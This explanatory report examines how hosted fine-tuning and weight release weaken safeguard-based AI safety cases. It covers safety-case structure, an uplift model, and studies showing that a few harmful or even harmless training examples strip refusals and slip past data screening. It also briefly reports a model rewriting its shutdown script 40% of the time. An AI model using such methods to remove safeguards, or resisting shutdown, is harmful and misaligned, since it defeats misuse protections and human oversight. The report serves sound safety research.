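# How Fine-Tuning Access and Weight Release Affect Safety Arguments Based on Safeguards

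## What is a safeguard-based safety argument, and what access can customers get?

A developer that offers a capable AI model to the public can defend the decision in two broad ways. It can show that the model is too weak to help anyone do serious harm, or it can accept that the model could help and point to measures that prevent this. These measures, usually called safeguards, include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that catch what the model fails to refuse, and staff and software that watch for abuse. An argument that depends on them is a safeguard-based argument. Most safeguards work only while the developer, or someone it trusts, runs the model. Customers often want more access than this allows. They may want to train the model further on their own data, or to download it and run it themselves.

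According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the American AI company opened its new language model to customers on 5 November 2026 through Tinker, its hosted service, but held back the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Customers could query the model and train their own variants of it, but they could not download those variants. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside testers had finished their work, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. It therefore allowed training on its own servers at once, but treated releasing the weights as a separate decision that needed more evidence.

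DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, turned the same distinction into a rule on 3 December. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), its new risk policy requires one approval for putting a model online and another for letting people download it. A test from the week before shows why one approval might not cover both. Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Testing the model only with the guardrails on would therefore have understated the rate without them by a factor of more than three. This result comes from one model in one test, and resisting shutdown is a different risk from helping a customer build a weapon.

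### The safety case and its four parts

A safety case is the document in which a developer sets out this kind of reasoning in full. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. The burden of proof falls on the developer, so a reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe.

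Every safety case has four parts, and Buhl and colleagues illustrate them with a sketch for an imaginary model.

- **Scope** fixes the system, the setting and the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can reach the model through an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests. An AI assistant watches the traffic and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The scope also allows for some improvement after release, including a year's expected progress in prompting and in the software people build around models. Beyond that allowance the developer must write a new case.
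- **Objectives** say what "safe enough" means. The sketch sets the limit at a yearly chance of one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
- **Arguments** break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it.
- **Evidence** supports the smaller claims. It includes test results, forecasts, and reports from red-teamers, people whose job is to attack a system and find its faults.

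Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for it as an adequate safety case. They also note that critics think safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. The part of a safety case most relevant to customer access is its scope, which Buhl and colleagues want to state whether the developer will release the weights or offer the model only through an API. A case written for one of those settings may give no support in the other.

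### Four types of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer might use into four types.

In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. To support this claim, a red team works out what people could attempt if everyone had unrestricted access to the model, designs test tasks that stand in for those plans, and trains the model to do them. The argument succeeds only if the model still fails the tasks after this training.

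A *control* argument claims more narrowly that the model could not cause the harm given the measures around it. The developer assumes that some users will try their best strategy, and must show that the measures defeat it.

*Trustworthiness* means the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as the developer intends. For instance, it keeps refusing when users try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a refusal.

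In a *deference* argument, the developer relies on AI advisers that are at least as credible as human judges to judge that the system is safe. This argument applies to much more advanced systems and has little bearing on customer access for now.

A safeguard-based argument usually mixes control with trustworthiness. Filters and monitoring are measures around the model, while refusal is the model's own behaviour.

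Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the four types in the order given as models grow more powerful. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect early safety cases to rest on inability, and later ones to add safeguards once systems have significantly more dangerous capabilities. Their own sketch shows why. Its scope mentions training meant to make the model harmless and the AI assistant that flags violations, but the argument uses neither, because its central claim is that the system could not do serious harm even if it tried. Turning off the assistant would not weaken the support for that claim.

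A developer cannot make an inability argument once tests show that a model can do the dangerous thing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives the example of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks on its own. At first, Anthropic restricted access to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare their defences.

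The first two types of argument differ in which settings they cover. An inability argument covers every realistic setting, including those in which customers retrain the model or own a copy, so it still holds under wider access if the tests were good enough. For that, the red team has to be roughly as inventive as all the people who will later work with the model. A control argument covers only one setting with one set of measures. If some of those measures are removed, its conclusion may still be true, but the developer no longer has grounds for it.

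### Weights, fine-tuning and the place of each safeguard

A language model is a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active at a time. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights step by step to improve its predictions. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

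Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. A law firm might use its own contracts so that the model drafts in the firm's style. In a 2025 report quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, compared an ordinary model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit. The comparison leaves out that the same weights encode both a model's legal vocabulary and its tendency to refuse requests, so training meant to change the vocabulary can also change the refusals.

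In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies the examples, and the provider trains the model on its own servers and keeps the resulting weights. Services differ in how much they let the customer decide. Tinker gives customers a lot of freedom, letting them bring their own data, training procedure and loss function (the formula that scores the model's output during training).

Refusal training is the only common safeguard stored in the model's weights. It is a form of fine-tuning in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. Every copy of the model therefore includes it, and anyone who can train a copy further can weaken it. Thinking Machines acknowledges this about its own releases, writing that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

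The other safeguards run on the provider's servers:

- **Classifiers** are separate models that read each request before it reaches the main model, or each answer before it reaches the user, and block what they judge harmful.
- **Logging** keeps a record of the traffic. Reviewers can then spot a pattern that no single request would reveal, such as one user who splits a dangerous project into many innocent-looking questions.
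- **Identity checks** tie an account to a person or a company.
- **Bans** cut an account off, and work better when an identity check stops the user from simply opening another.
- **Patching** means that the provider repairs a weakness, for example a new jailbreak, for every user at once.

None of these five comes with a download. The business reporter 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, points out that the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers are not included with the weights. DeepSeek therefore runs tests without these guardrails on every model it plans to release for download. The tests cover four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation, and loss of control.

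Someone who downloads a model can install their own filters, and OpenAI has published safety classifiers that anyone can download. The chip maker NVIDIA, which lists the first Inkling model in its catalogue, advises those who build on it to add content filtering, rate limits, monitoring and moderation. A hospital or a bank will probably follow this advice, but the safety case has to cover the conduct of people who want the model for an attack, and they have no reason to follow it.

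### The levels of access

Wider access is any step that lets customers do more with a model. The table gives the main levels, beginning with the narrowest.

| Level of access | What the customer can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Type requests into the developer's app or website | All the safeguards, and the instructions that frame each conversation | ChatGPT |
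| API | Send requests from their own software, in bulk and with their own instructions | All the safeguards | GPT-6.2 through OpenAI's API |
| API with exemptions | The same, with reduced monitoring or no stored record | Refusals, live classifiers, identity checks, bans and patching | OpenAI's "zero data retention" |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model further and use the result | The server-side safeguards; the refusals may change | Inkling 2 Small on Tinker at its launch |
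| Weights on a customer's or cloud partner's hardware | Run the model on machines the developer does not operate, within the contract | What the contract and the hardware secure | Models on Amazon Bedrock |
| Public weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Nothing, once the copy has left | DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence |

These levels are ordered by how much of the model the customer gets. Danger does not rise evenly from one level to the next, because the steps remove different safeguards. At the third level, for example, the customer's content is exempt from storage. By 2025 OpenAI normally kept API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but it let approved customers choose this exemption. Firms that handle medical or financial records have ordinary reasons to want it. The model still refuses harmful requests and classifiers can still read each request as it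 passes, but nobody can search a month of traffic for a user who asked many innocent-looking questions. When a customer has hosted fine-tuning instead, the provider may have full logs, but the fine-tuning may have weakened the model's refusals. A safety argument would be harder to make for a customer with both the exemption and fine-tuning than for a customer with only one of them.

Thinking Machines places hosted fine-tuning between query access and open weights. In its view, hosted fine-tuning increases the worst harm a misuser could cause, but the provider can still monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. On Tinker, very little separates hosted fine-tuning from open weights. The company said that customers would be able to download their checkpoints, the saved weights of their own variants, when it released the weights of Inkling 2 Small. It also concedes that it has not yet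 decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

Providers can also narrow access. OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that organisations new to its self-serve fine-tuning platform could no longer start training there. Since 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have also been unable to start training, and the remaining customers will lose the option by January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Tessl links the closure to newer models needing less fine-tuning, so the closure is weak evidence that OpenAI thought the service unsafe.

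Contractual access to weights takes several forms, and the name of a cloud service does not always show which one applies. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud as cloud providers for its models without specifying whose machines hold the weights or who reviews the traffic. According to Amazon's general documentation for Bedrock, copies of models sit in accounts that Amazon runs and the models' developers cannot enter. The developers therefore see neither the prompts nor the answers, and any monitoring falls to Amazon. In 2025, Google began to offer its Gemini models on hardware in customers' own data centres, including sites with no internet connection. A developer cannot monitor a disconnected site live, and someone has to install each patch there before it takes effect.

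With public weights the developer gives up even that, and cannot reverse the decision.

Weights can also get out without the developer deciding to release them. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive explained that it had been leaked by an employee of an early customer, which had permission to hold the weights. A thief who keeps the weights private may be worse for the developer, which might never learn that its safeguards no longer apply. Clymer and colleagues list weight security among the assumptions a developer must justify before it argues about the model's behaviour, along with the assumption that companies with fine-tuning access will obey the terms of service. The largest developers do not seem to regard weight security as settled. The technology reporter 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic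 both announced on 1 December that they would slow down to strengthen weight security and alignment work.

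## Which steps of such an argument depend on the developer controlling access?

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out a full safeguard-based argument for an imaginary developer. The developer offers an AI assistant through an API. Its own tests have shown that, without safeguards, the assistant would give meaningful help towards one kind of large-scale harm. That rules out an inability argument, so the case has to rest on the safeguards.

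Clymer and colleagues leave fine-tuning and downloads out of their example. But they number every claim and list the evidence under it, so a reader can work out how wider access would affect each claim.

### The claims and how they fit together

The top claim, C0, is that the assistant does not increase a class of risks above some threshold, T. The threshold is an amount of expected harm, such as deaths per year or financial damage. Three claims support C0:

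- C1: The assistant can push risk past the threshold in only one way, by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.
- C2: If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, risk through that pathway will stay below T.
- C3: The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is on offer.

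Nearly all the detail is under C2. The developer argues that it will correct problems within a month (C2.1), that its tests give a cautious upper limit for the risk one month ahead (C2.2), and that this limit is currently below T (C2.3). C2.2 has its own sub-claims about the test and the risk model.

C2 is a conditional that states what follows if the safeguards stay in place, and C3 states that they will. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend building every deductive step of a safety case from two simple rules, and this step uses both. The first rule joins separate claims into one. The second, modus ponens, goes from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". Without A, a reader can infer nothing about B, however well the developer has established the conditional. So if C3 fails, C0 has no support, even if C2 is still true.

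### The evidence for C2

The hypothetical developer uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and bans. Every 24 hours, it patches the model and classifiers against newly found jailbreaks. It reports the worst users to the authorities. It also pays bounties for jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might pay.

A red team then measures how much time an attacker needs to get past these safeguards. Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole pathway. They keep the set from the staff who build the safeguards, so nobody can tune the safeguards to the test. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant's answer would be without safeguards). The results give each red-teamer a curve that shows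 how many requests they got answered for a given amount of time spent on evasion.

Two of the safeguards, account bans and patching, need special handling in the test. Constant bans would interrupt the red-teamers' work, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds time to their score. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks to measure how much time to add. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any request, could finish the whole set of requests before the next daily patch, while a real novice could use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore patches after every three successful requests during the test, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

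The result is reliable only to the extent that the red team tries hard to break the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore give the contractors a bonus for breaking them, bar them from holding shares in the developer, and drop those who do much worse than the rest.

Three policies extend the evidence past launch day:

1. The developer tests before deployment, and deploys only if estimated risk is below T.
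2. It keeps testing while the assistant is on offer, and lets the red team search the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks as real attackers would.
3. If a test predicts that risk will pass T, the developer corrects the deployment within one month. It can strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

The month stands for however long a developer expects to need. All three policies assume that the developer can still change or stop what it is testing.

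### What each claim is worth after access widens

Safety engineers in other industries have long dealt with such changes. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe a method developed with support from the engine maker Rolls-Royce. In the damage phase, an engineer marks the part of the argument that a change challenges and follows the links to every claim that might be affected. In the recovery phase, the engineer repairs the argument from the top down. Some changes affect only one piece of evidence, but a change of context can affect more of the argument because every claim below inherits that context. Context here means the conditions under which the developer makes its claims, including who can do what with the model.

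The table applies the damage phase to the misuse case. "Kept" means the old evidence still supports the claim. "Needs new evidence" means the developer could support the claim again with further work. "Lost" means no test of the same kind would restore the support, because what the claim describes no longer exists.

| Claim | Under hosted fine-tuning | After weight release |
|---|---|---|
| C0: the assistant does not raise risk above T | Needs new evidence | Lost |
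| C1: the only danger is help to novices on one pathway | Needs new evidence: training may add skills | Needs new evidence: nobody limits the training |
| C2: if safeguards and policies stay in place, risk stays below T | Kept, as a conditional | Kept, as a conditional |
| C2.1: the developer corrects problems within a month | Kept: it can switch off a customer's variant | Lost: it cannot recall copies |
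| C2.2: evaluations cautiously bound risk a month ahead | Needs new evidence | Lost |
| C2.2.1: the main evaluation is cautious | Needs new evidence | Lost |
| C2.2.1.2: the test requests represent real ones | Kept | Kept |
| C2.2.1.3: the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | Needs new evidence: refusals may differ in every variant | Lost: the server-side safeguards are absent |
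| C2.2.1.4: red-teamers are better equipped than novices | Needs new evidence: they must be able to fine-tune too | Needs new evidence: novices can download experts' work |
| C2.2.1.5: the model behaves in use as it did in the test | Needs new evidence | Lost: there is no longer one model in use |
| C2.2.2: estimates for bans and patching are cautious | Kept for bans; patching needs new evidence | Lost |
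| C2.2.3: the risk model does not understate current risk | Needs new evidence | Needs new evidence |
| C2.2.4: the risk model bounds the next month if safeguards suddenly fail | Needs new evidence | Needs new evidence |
| C2.3: the bound is below T, and timely correction keeps it there | Needs new evidence | Lost |
| C3: safeguards stay in place and effective | Lost for refusals; the rest needs new evidence | Lost |

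C2 survives in both columns, even though many of its sub-claims do not, because it assumes that the safeguards are in place. Under that assumption, the service is the one the red team tested, so the sub-claims hold. But the table marks the sub-claims against the service the developer would actually be running.

Some of these marks are matters of judgement. C2.2.1.2 is kept because a novice on the same pathway needs the same information whether or not the model is fine-tuned. If fine-tuning opened a second pathway, C1 would fail first, and the set of requests would have to grow. C2.1 is kept under hosted fine-tuning because the provider can delete a variant. However, one of the usual corrections works less well, because new refusal training for the base model does not reach variants that customers have already made. The provider has to retrain those variants, withdraw them, or depend on its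 classifiers.

C2.2.1.5 is marked because it depends on who supplies the training data. To show that the model's behaviour in the test is representative, Clymer and colleagues argue that conditions in use will differ little from those in the test. They also dismiss data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data, on the ground that nobody able to do it would want to help novices. That assumption is reasonable when only the developer chooses the training data, but hosted fine-tuning lets every customer supply some.

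### Why C3 fails first

The developer supports C3 only with its own commitment to the three policies and a judgement that nobody outside the company ["seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards"]. This may be enough for an API, where an outsider would have to break in or steal the weights. But hosted fine-tuning makes many customers capable of altering the model's refusals, and experiments on fine-tuned models show that some do so without meaning to.

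For public weights, there is direct evidence against the judgement. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models that can run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals between January 2024 and early March 2026. A language model classified the repositories, and many of the models are small, so the counts are weak evidence of how much serious harm anyone could do with them. They do show that outsiders are able and willing to remove refusals. Some may do so without meaning any harm, for example to let hobbyists write fiction, but anyone who downloads the modified model can use it for other purposes.

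The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. However, a novice doesn't need the skill if they can find a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed. 10a Labs found that the people who remove safeguards and the people who repackage the resulting models are mostly different, with only 24% of producers also redistributing. Others had made roughly 1,800 repackaged copies from one producer's 192 originals.

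The misuse case cannot establish C0 without C3, because it needs C1, C2 and C3 together and has no separate support for C0. Kelly and McDermid describe an argument that did have separate support. A reactor control system had to respond within five seconds, and the engineers had calculated a worst case of 2.7 seconds and, separately, measured one of 2.4 seconds. When someone found a flaw in the tool used for the calculation, the measurement still supported the claim, though the argument was weaker.

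### A voided argument and an unsafe model

None of this proves that the assistant is dangerous after wider access. Barrett and colleagues, who apply an existing method for assessing safety cases to AI, distinguish false claims from unsupported ones. A claim is false if someone establishes a fact that contradicts it. It is unsupported if a doubt about its support is justified or unresolved. An unsupported claim makes every claim above it unsupported, including the top-level claim, but does not make them false.

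If C1, C2 and C3 together guarantee C0, and the developer is 99% confident in each, the doubts add up to at most 3%, so confidence in C0 is at least 97%. If confidence in C3 then drops to 10%, the same calculation guarantees only 8% confidence in C0. Actual confidence could be higher, because the assistant might still be safe for a reason the argument didn't use. Perhaps very few people attempt this kind of harm, or society can absorb it. But the developer can no longer use this argument to show that the assistant is safe.

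A voided argument still matters for the decision because the burden of proof is on the developer. In this example, there is also a separate reason for worry. The developer built a safeguard-based case because its own tests put the unguarded assistant in a higher risk category, and those results still apply after the weights are released. Unlike the failure of C3 alone, they are evidence of danger, though they come from cautious estimates and may overstate the risk. A developer whose model had never shown a dangerous capability could lose the same argument and have much less reason to worry.

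To go beyond "unsupported", the developer needs an estimate of how much risk the unguarded model adds.

### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues estimate that added risk, or uplift, by comparing a world with the guarded assistant to a world without any assistant. In slightly simplified notation, their equations are:

```
Uplift = R(guarded) − R(none)

R(none)    = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
R(guarded) = a × D × ∫ p_guarded(t) f(t) dt

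p_guarded( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unguarded( r/Q )
```

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year, and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The integral averages that chance over attempts of every length.

The last line uses the red team's results. *Q* is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with an unguarded assistant, and *E(r)* is the total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered. Someone with the guarded assistant reaches the same chance of success as someone with the unguarded one, but later, because evading the safeguards takes extra time.

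The version above corrects an apparent slip in the equation for R(none). Clymer and colleagues print the curve for the unguarded assistant, but by their definitions it should be the curve with no assistant. As printed, the equation would make uplift negative whenever the safeguards slowed anyone down.

An invented example shows how the model works. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each lasting 100 days, and a novice can use one answer a day. Each day of work adds 0.01% to the chance of success without AI, and 0.06% with an unguarded AI model. Damage here is the number of successes, so *D* is 1.

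| Situation | Requests answered in 100 days | Chance of success per attempt | Successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 1% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Evasion costs 4 days per request | 20 | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Evasion costs 2 days once | 98 | 5.88% | 0.588 | 0.488 |
| No safeguards | 100 | 6% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the safeguards add four days to each request, every answer takes five days in all, so only 20 requests fit into the attempt. The safeguards then remove 96% of the uplift, even though a determined novice gets past them 20 times. A one-off delay of two days removes only 2.4% of the uplift.

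Fine-tuning can turn a delay on every request into a one-time delay, because someone can train the refusals away instead of finding a new way around them each time. A one-time delay would have to last 80 days to protect as well as a delay of four days per request. This example assumes that refusals are the only obstacle. On a provider's servers, classifiers and bans can still slow each request or make the customer start again. If the provider caught and deleted the altered model after every ten requests, and a new one took another two days, the customer would have time for 82 requests and uplift would be about 0.39.

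Uplift rises further when people share weights, because one person can remove the safeguards and others can use the result. Even if removing them took 80 days, one of the ten novices could do it and give the modified model to the other nine, and uplift would be about 0.45. If a hobbyist removed them first and published the modified model, all ten would start with it, and uplift would be 0.5.

Most published measurements of safeguards cover the one-off time or expense of defeating them. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by a co-author of the safety case, Davies reported that his team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost of finding one at $58 for the weakest of four models and above an estimated $14,000 for the two strongest,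 for which the testers found none. In the example, a single day's search would make little difference, because 99 requests would still fit. Defending an API therefore depends heavily on patching and bans, which make the attacker search again but do not affect a downloaded copy. Davies also reports much less progress on safeguards against attackers who can change the weights directly.

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and as one of many possible ways to estimate uplift. They list six assumptions behind it and say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. They advise treating the result with care if it depends heavily on the details. They also warn that an overly cautious model would keep raising false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The approach suits harms that take weeks of work and many answers,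 but is poorly suited to harms that need only a handful of requests or that have too many routes for any set of test requests to represent.

Some assumptions that are safe for an API become doubtful after a release. One is that a novice gains nothing from more than a fixed number of requests a day. Someone with a private copy has no rate limit and can leave software running overnight. Another is that the number of attempts is the same with and without the assistant. If a public, unguarded model drew in ten more people in the example, there would be 1.2 successes a year, compared with 0.1 without the model, so uplift would be 1.1. The equations would give only 1.0 because they use the same number of attempts in both cases, and so include a small chance of success for the ten newcomers even without the model, when they would never have tried.

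The unguarded curve may also be too low. Clymer and colleagues base it on an assistant that the developer has trained to answer every request. A customer could train the model further on specialist material, so the developer would need to test a version trained to be good at the harmful task.

### Three months to respond

Safeguards can also fail after launch, when far more people are looking for weaknesses than any red team could employ. Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to assess whether responding within one month is fast enough for the developer in the example.

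The simulation starts attempts at random times during the deployment. At a chosen moment, someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and the safeguards stop working for everyone at once. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress, but from then on they advance as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant. The simulation then adds up the expected damage on each day and averages over many runs.

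Risk rises gradually after the safeguards fail because attempts to cause harm take a long time. Someone who finishes an attempt the next day has had only one day of unguarded help. With the parameters that Clymer and colleagues chose, which are examples rather than measurements, risk takes three months to cross the threshold. A developer that responds within one month can therefore act well before then, even if it cannot repair the safeguards and has to restrict access. A month would be much too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

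The invented example shows how much the delay helps a developer who can withdraw the assistant. Suppose the four-day safeguards fail completely on day 0. By day 30, uplift has risen from a yearly rate of 0.02 to about 0.16. If the developer withdraws the assistant then, uplift stops rising. Novices who had some unguarded help keep their advantage until their attempts end. The last of them has finished by day 130, and uplift is then zero. If the developer cannot withdraw the assistant, uplift reaches 0.5 on day 100 and stays there.

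So the slow start is useful only to someone who can end the exposure. A provider of hosted fine-tuning usually can if it notices the problem in time, because it holds the weights of every variant. After a public release, nobody can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes open-weight models as spreading irreversibly on the web. If the developer kept testing its released model and learned in the first month that risk was heading past the threshold, it would have two months' warning but no way to withdraw or change the copies already downloaded.

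*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the same safety case, mentions one response that remains, which is to strengthen society's defences, for example by hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the equations, this would lower *D* or the chance of success, but that is a different argument from one about safeguards. Of the developer's own three policies, only the first, testing before deployment, can still prevent harm from that model, and it has to do so without the later corrections that the original case relied on. The assistant without safeguards had already failed that test when the developer decided that it needed them.

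## What still holds when customers can fine-tune a model on the developer's servers?

With hosted fine-tuning, the developer keeps control of the machines, logs and weights. But it can no longer assume that a customer's fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests as reliably as the model its red team tested.

### Why fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that refusal training set. The usual procedure adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the customer's example answers:

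```
loss(θ) = average of −log p_θ(answer | request), over the customer's examples
```

Here θ stands for the weights, and p_θ is the probability the model gives to the customer's answer. Training starts from the provider's weights and adjusts them to make those answers more likely. If the examples include no harmful requests, the loss does not depend on how the model would respond to them, so training does nothing to preserve the model's refusals.

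Many services use LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Training can still change the model's refusals, because the model computes with both sets of weights. Google Cloud describes the output of its tuning jobs as a new model that combines newly learned parameters with the original model.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, looked for the point inside the model where the refusal gets lost. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on harmless data and obtained 138 variants. They also trained probes on the original models. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. These probes separated harmful requests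 from harmless ones, and the researchers applied them unchanged to every variant. They took readings at two places, the end of the user's request and the last piece of formatting before the answer begins, and measured the separation as

```
d' = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests)
     / pooled standard deviation of the scores
```

At the end of the request, every variant kept 0.97 to 1.13 times the original separation. Just before the answer, the variants whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 0.38 times the original. Information about which requests are harmful therefore remains in these models, but it has less effect on how they begin to answer. Cao and colleagues note that a probe shows what the activations contain, which may differ from what the model uses.

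In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the share of harmful requests the model answered had already risen by 9 percentage points after 200 harmless examples, and it eventually rose by 22.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report that refusal depends on a small number of directions in which the weights can move, and that training on harmful answers pushes the weights in almost exactly the opposite direction. They use this to explain why very little further training can restore refusals that fine-tuning has removed. Researchers dispute this account. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) cite work that found changes for safety and changes for capability harder to separate than the account implies.

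### Deliberate removal and accidental loss

In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM broke the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 10 examples for less than $0.20 (Stanford HAI, 2024). They also found that harmless, widely used training data could weaken a model's refusals.

More recent experiments confirm both results on newer models. To measure deliberate removal of safeguards, Zhang, He and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful questions with answers, after which each model answered more than 95% of harmful test requests. They then mixed 100 harmful examples into an ordinary dataset for writing SQL database queries. The Llama model trained on this mixture answered 96.7% of harmful requests. It still scored 97.3 on the SQL task, compared with 98.3 without the harmful examples, so a provider that checked only the model's performance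 on that task would not have noticed the problem.

Accidental loss of refusals is smaller on average and harder to predict. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned each model variant on 1,600 harmless examples and counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. With LoRA, one general set of instructions and answers weakened refusals in all 21 variants of seven models, a similar set did so in 18, and a set of coding instructions in 15. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly changed refusals by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the share of harmful requests answered rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the mathematics. A provider therefore can't safely rely on the subject of the training data to judge whether a fine-tuning job will weaken refusals.

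The table gives the share of harmful test requests that each model answered. Ranges cover several datasets and repeated runs.

| Model | Training data | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | Zhang, He and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 100 harmful examples | 23.6% | 98.5% | Zhang, He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | Zhang, He and colleagues |
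| Llama 3, 8B | Harmless dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 30.9% | Zhang, He and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmless SQL examples | 0% | 12.4% | Zhang, He and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1,600 harmless instructions, LoRA | 0.7% | 34–59% | Cao and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1,600 harmless instructions, all weights trained | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% | Cao and colleagues |
| Ministral 8B | 1,600 harmless instructions, LoRA | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | Cao and colleagues |
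| Qwen3 32B | 1,600 harmless instructions, LoRA | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | Cao and colleagues |

The two teams used different test requests and different judges, so only the before and after figures within a row are directly comparable. GPT-4.1 is the only commercial model in the table, and it is more than a year old. These percentages are not estimates for today's strongest models.

The two kinds of loss need different defences. A hostile customer knows that the refusals are gone and will adapt to whatever the provider does next, while an honest customer probably doesn't know and would accept a free repair. With an honest customer, the danger comes from other people, such as members of the public who discover that the customer's chatbot answers more than it should.

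### Before and during training

A provider can start by vetting the customers who want to fine-tune its models. The large cloud companies already vet organisations for some sensitive uses. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, only customers on an approved list can use the versions of Gemini 4 that have looser rules for defensive cybersecurity. Google Cloud also offers a programme that lets verified organisations use certain Claude models for cyber work. Both programmes control who may use a model, and a provider could apply the same checks to fine-tuning. There seems to be no published measurement of how many hostile customers such checks keep out. The checks also don't stop customers from weakening a model's safeguards by accident, and a vetted company may have thousands of unvetted users.

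The next step is to screen the training data. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the common practice, in which the provider runs classifiers over the dataset and rejects it if they flag too much. This should stop careless attempts, but determined customers can evade it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini used eight hostile datasets in their tests for *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), and all eight passed basic content moderation. Screening also can't catch customers who weaken the safeguards by accident, because their data contains nothing harmful.

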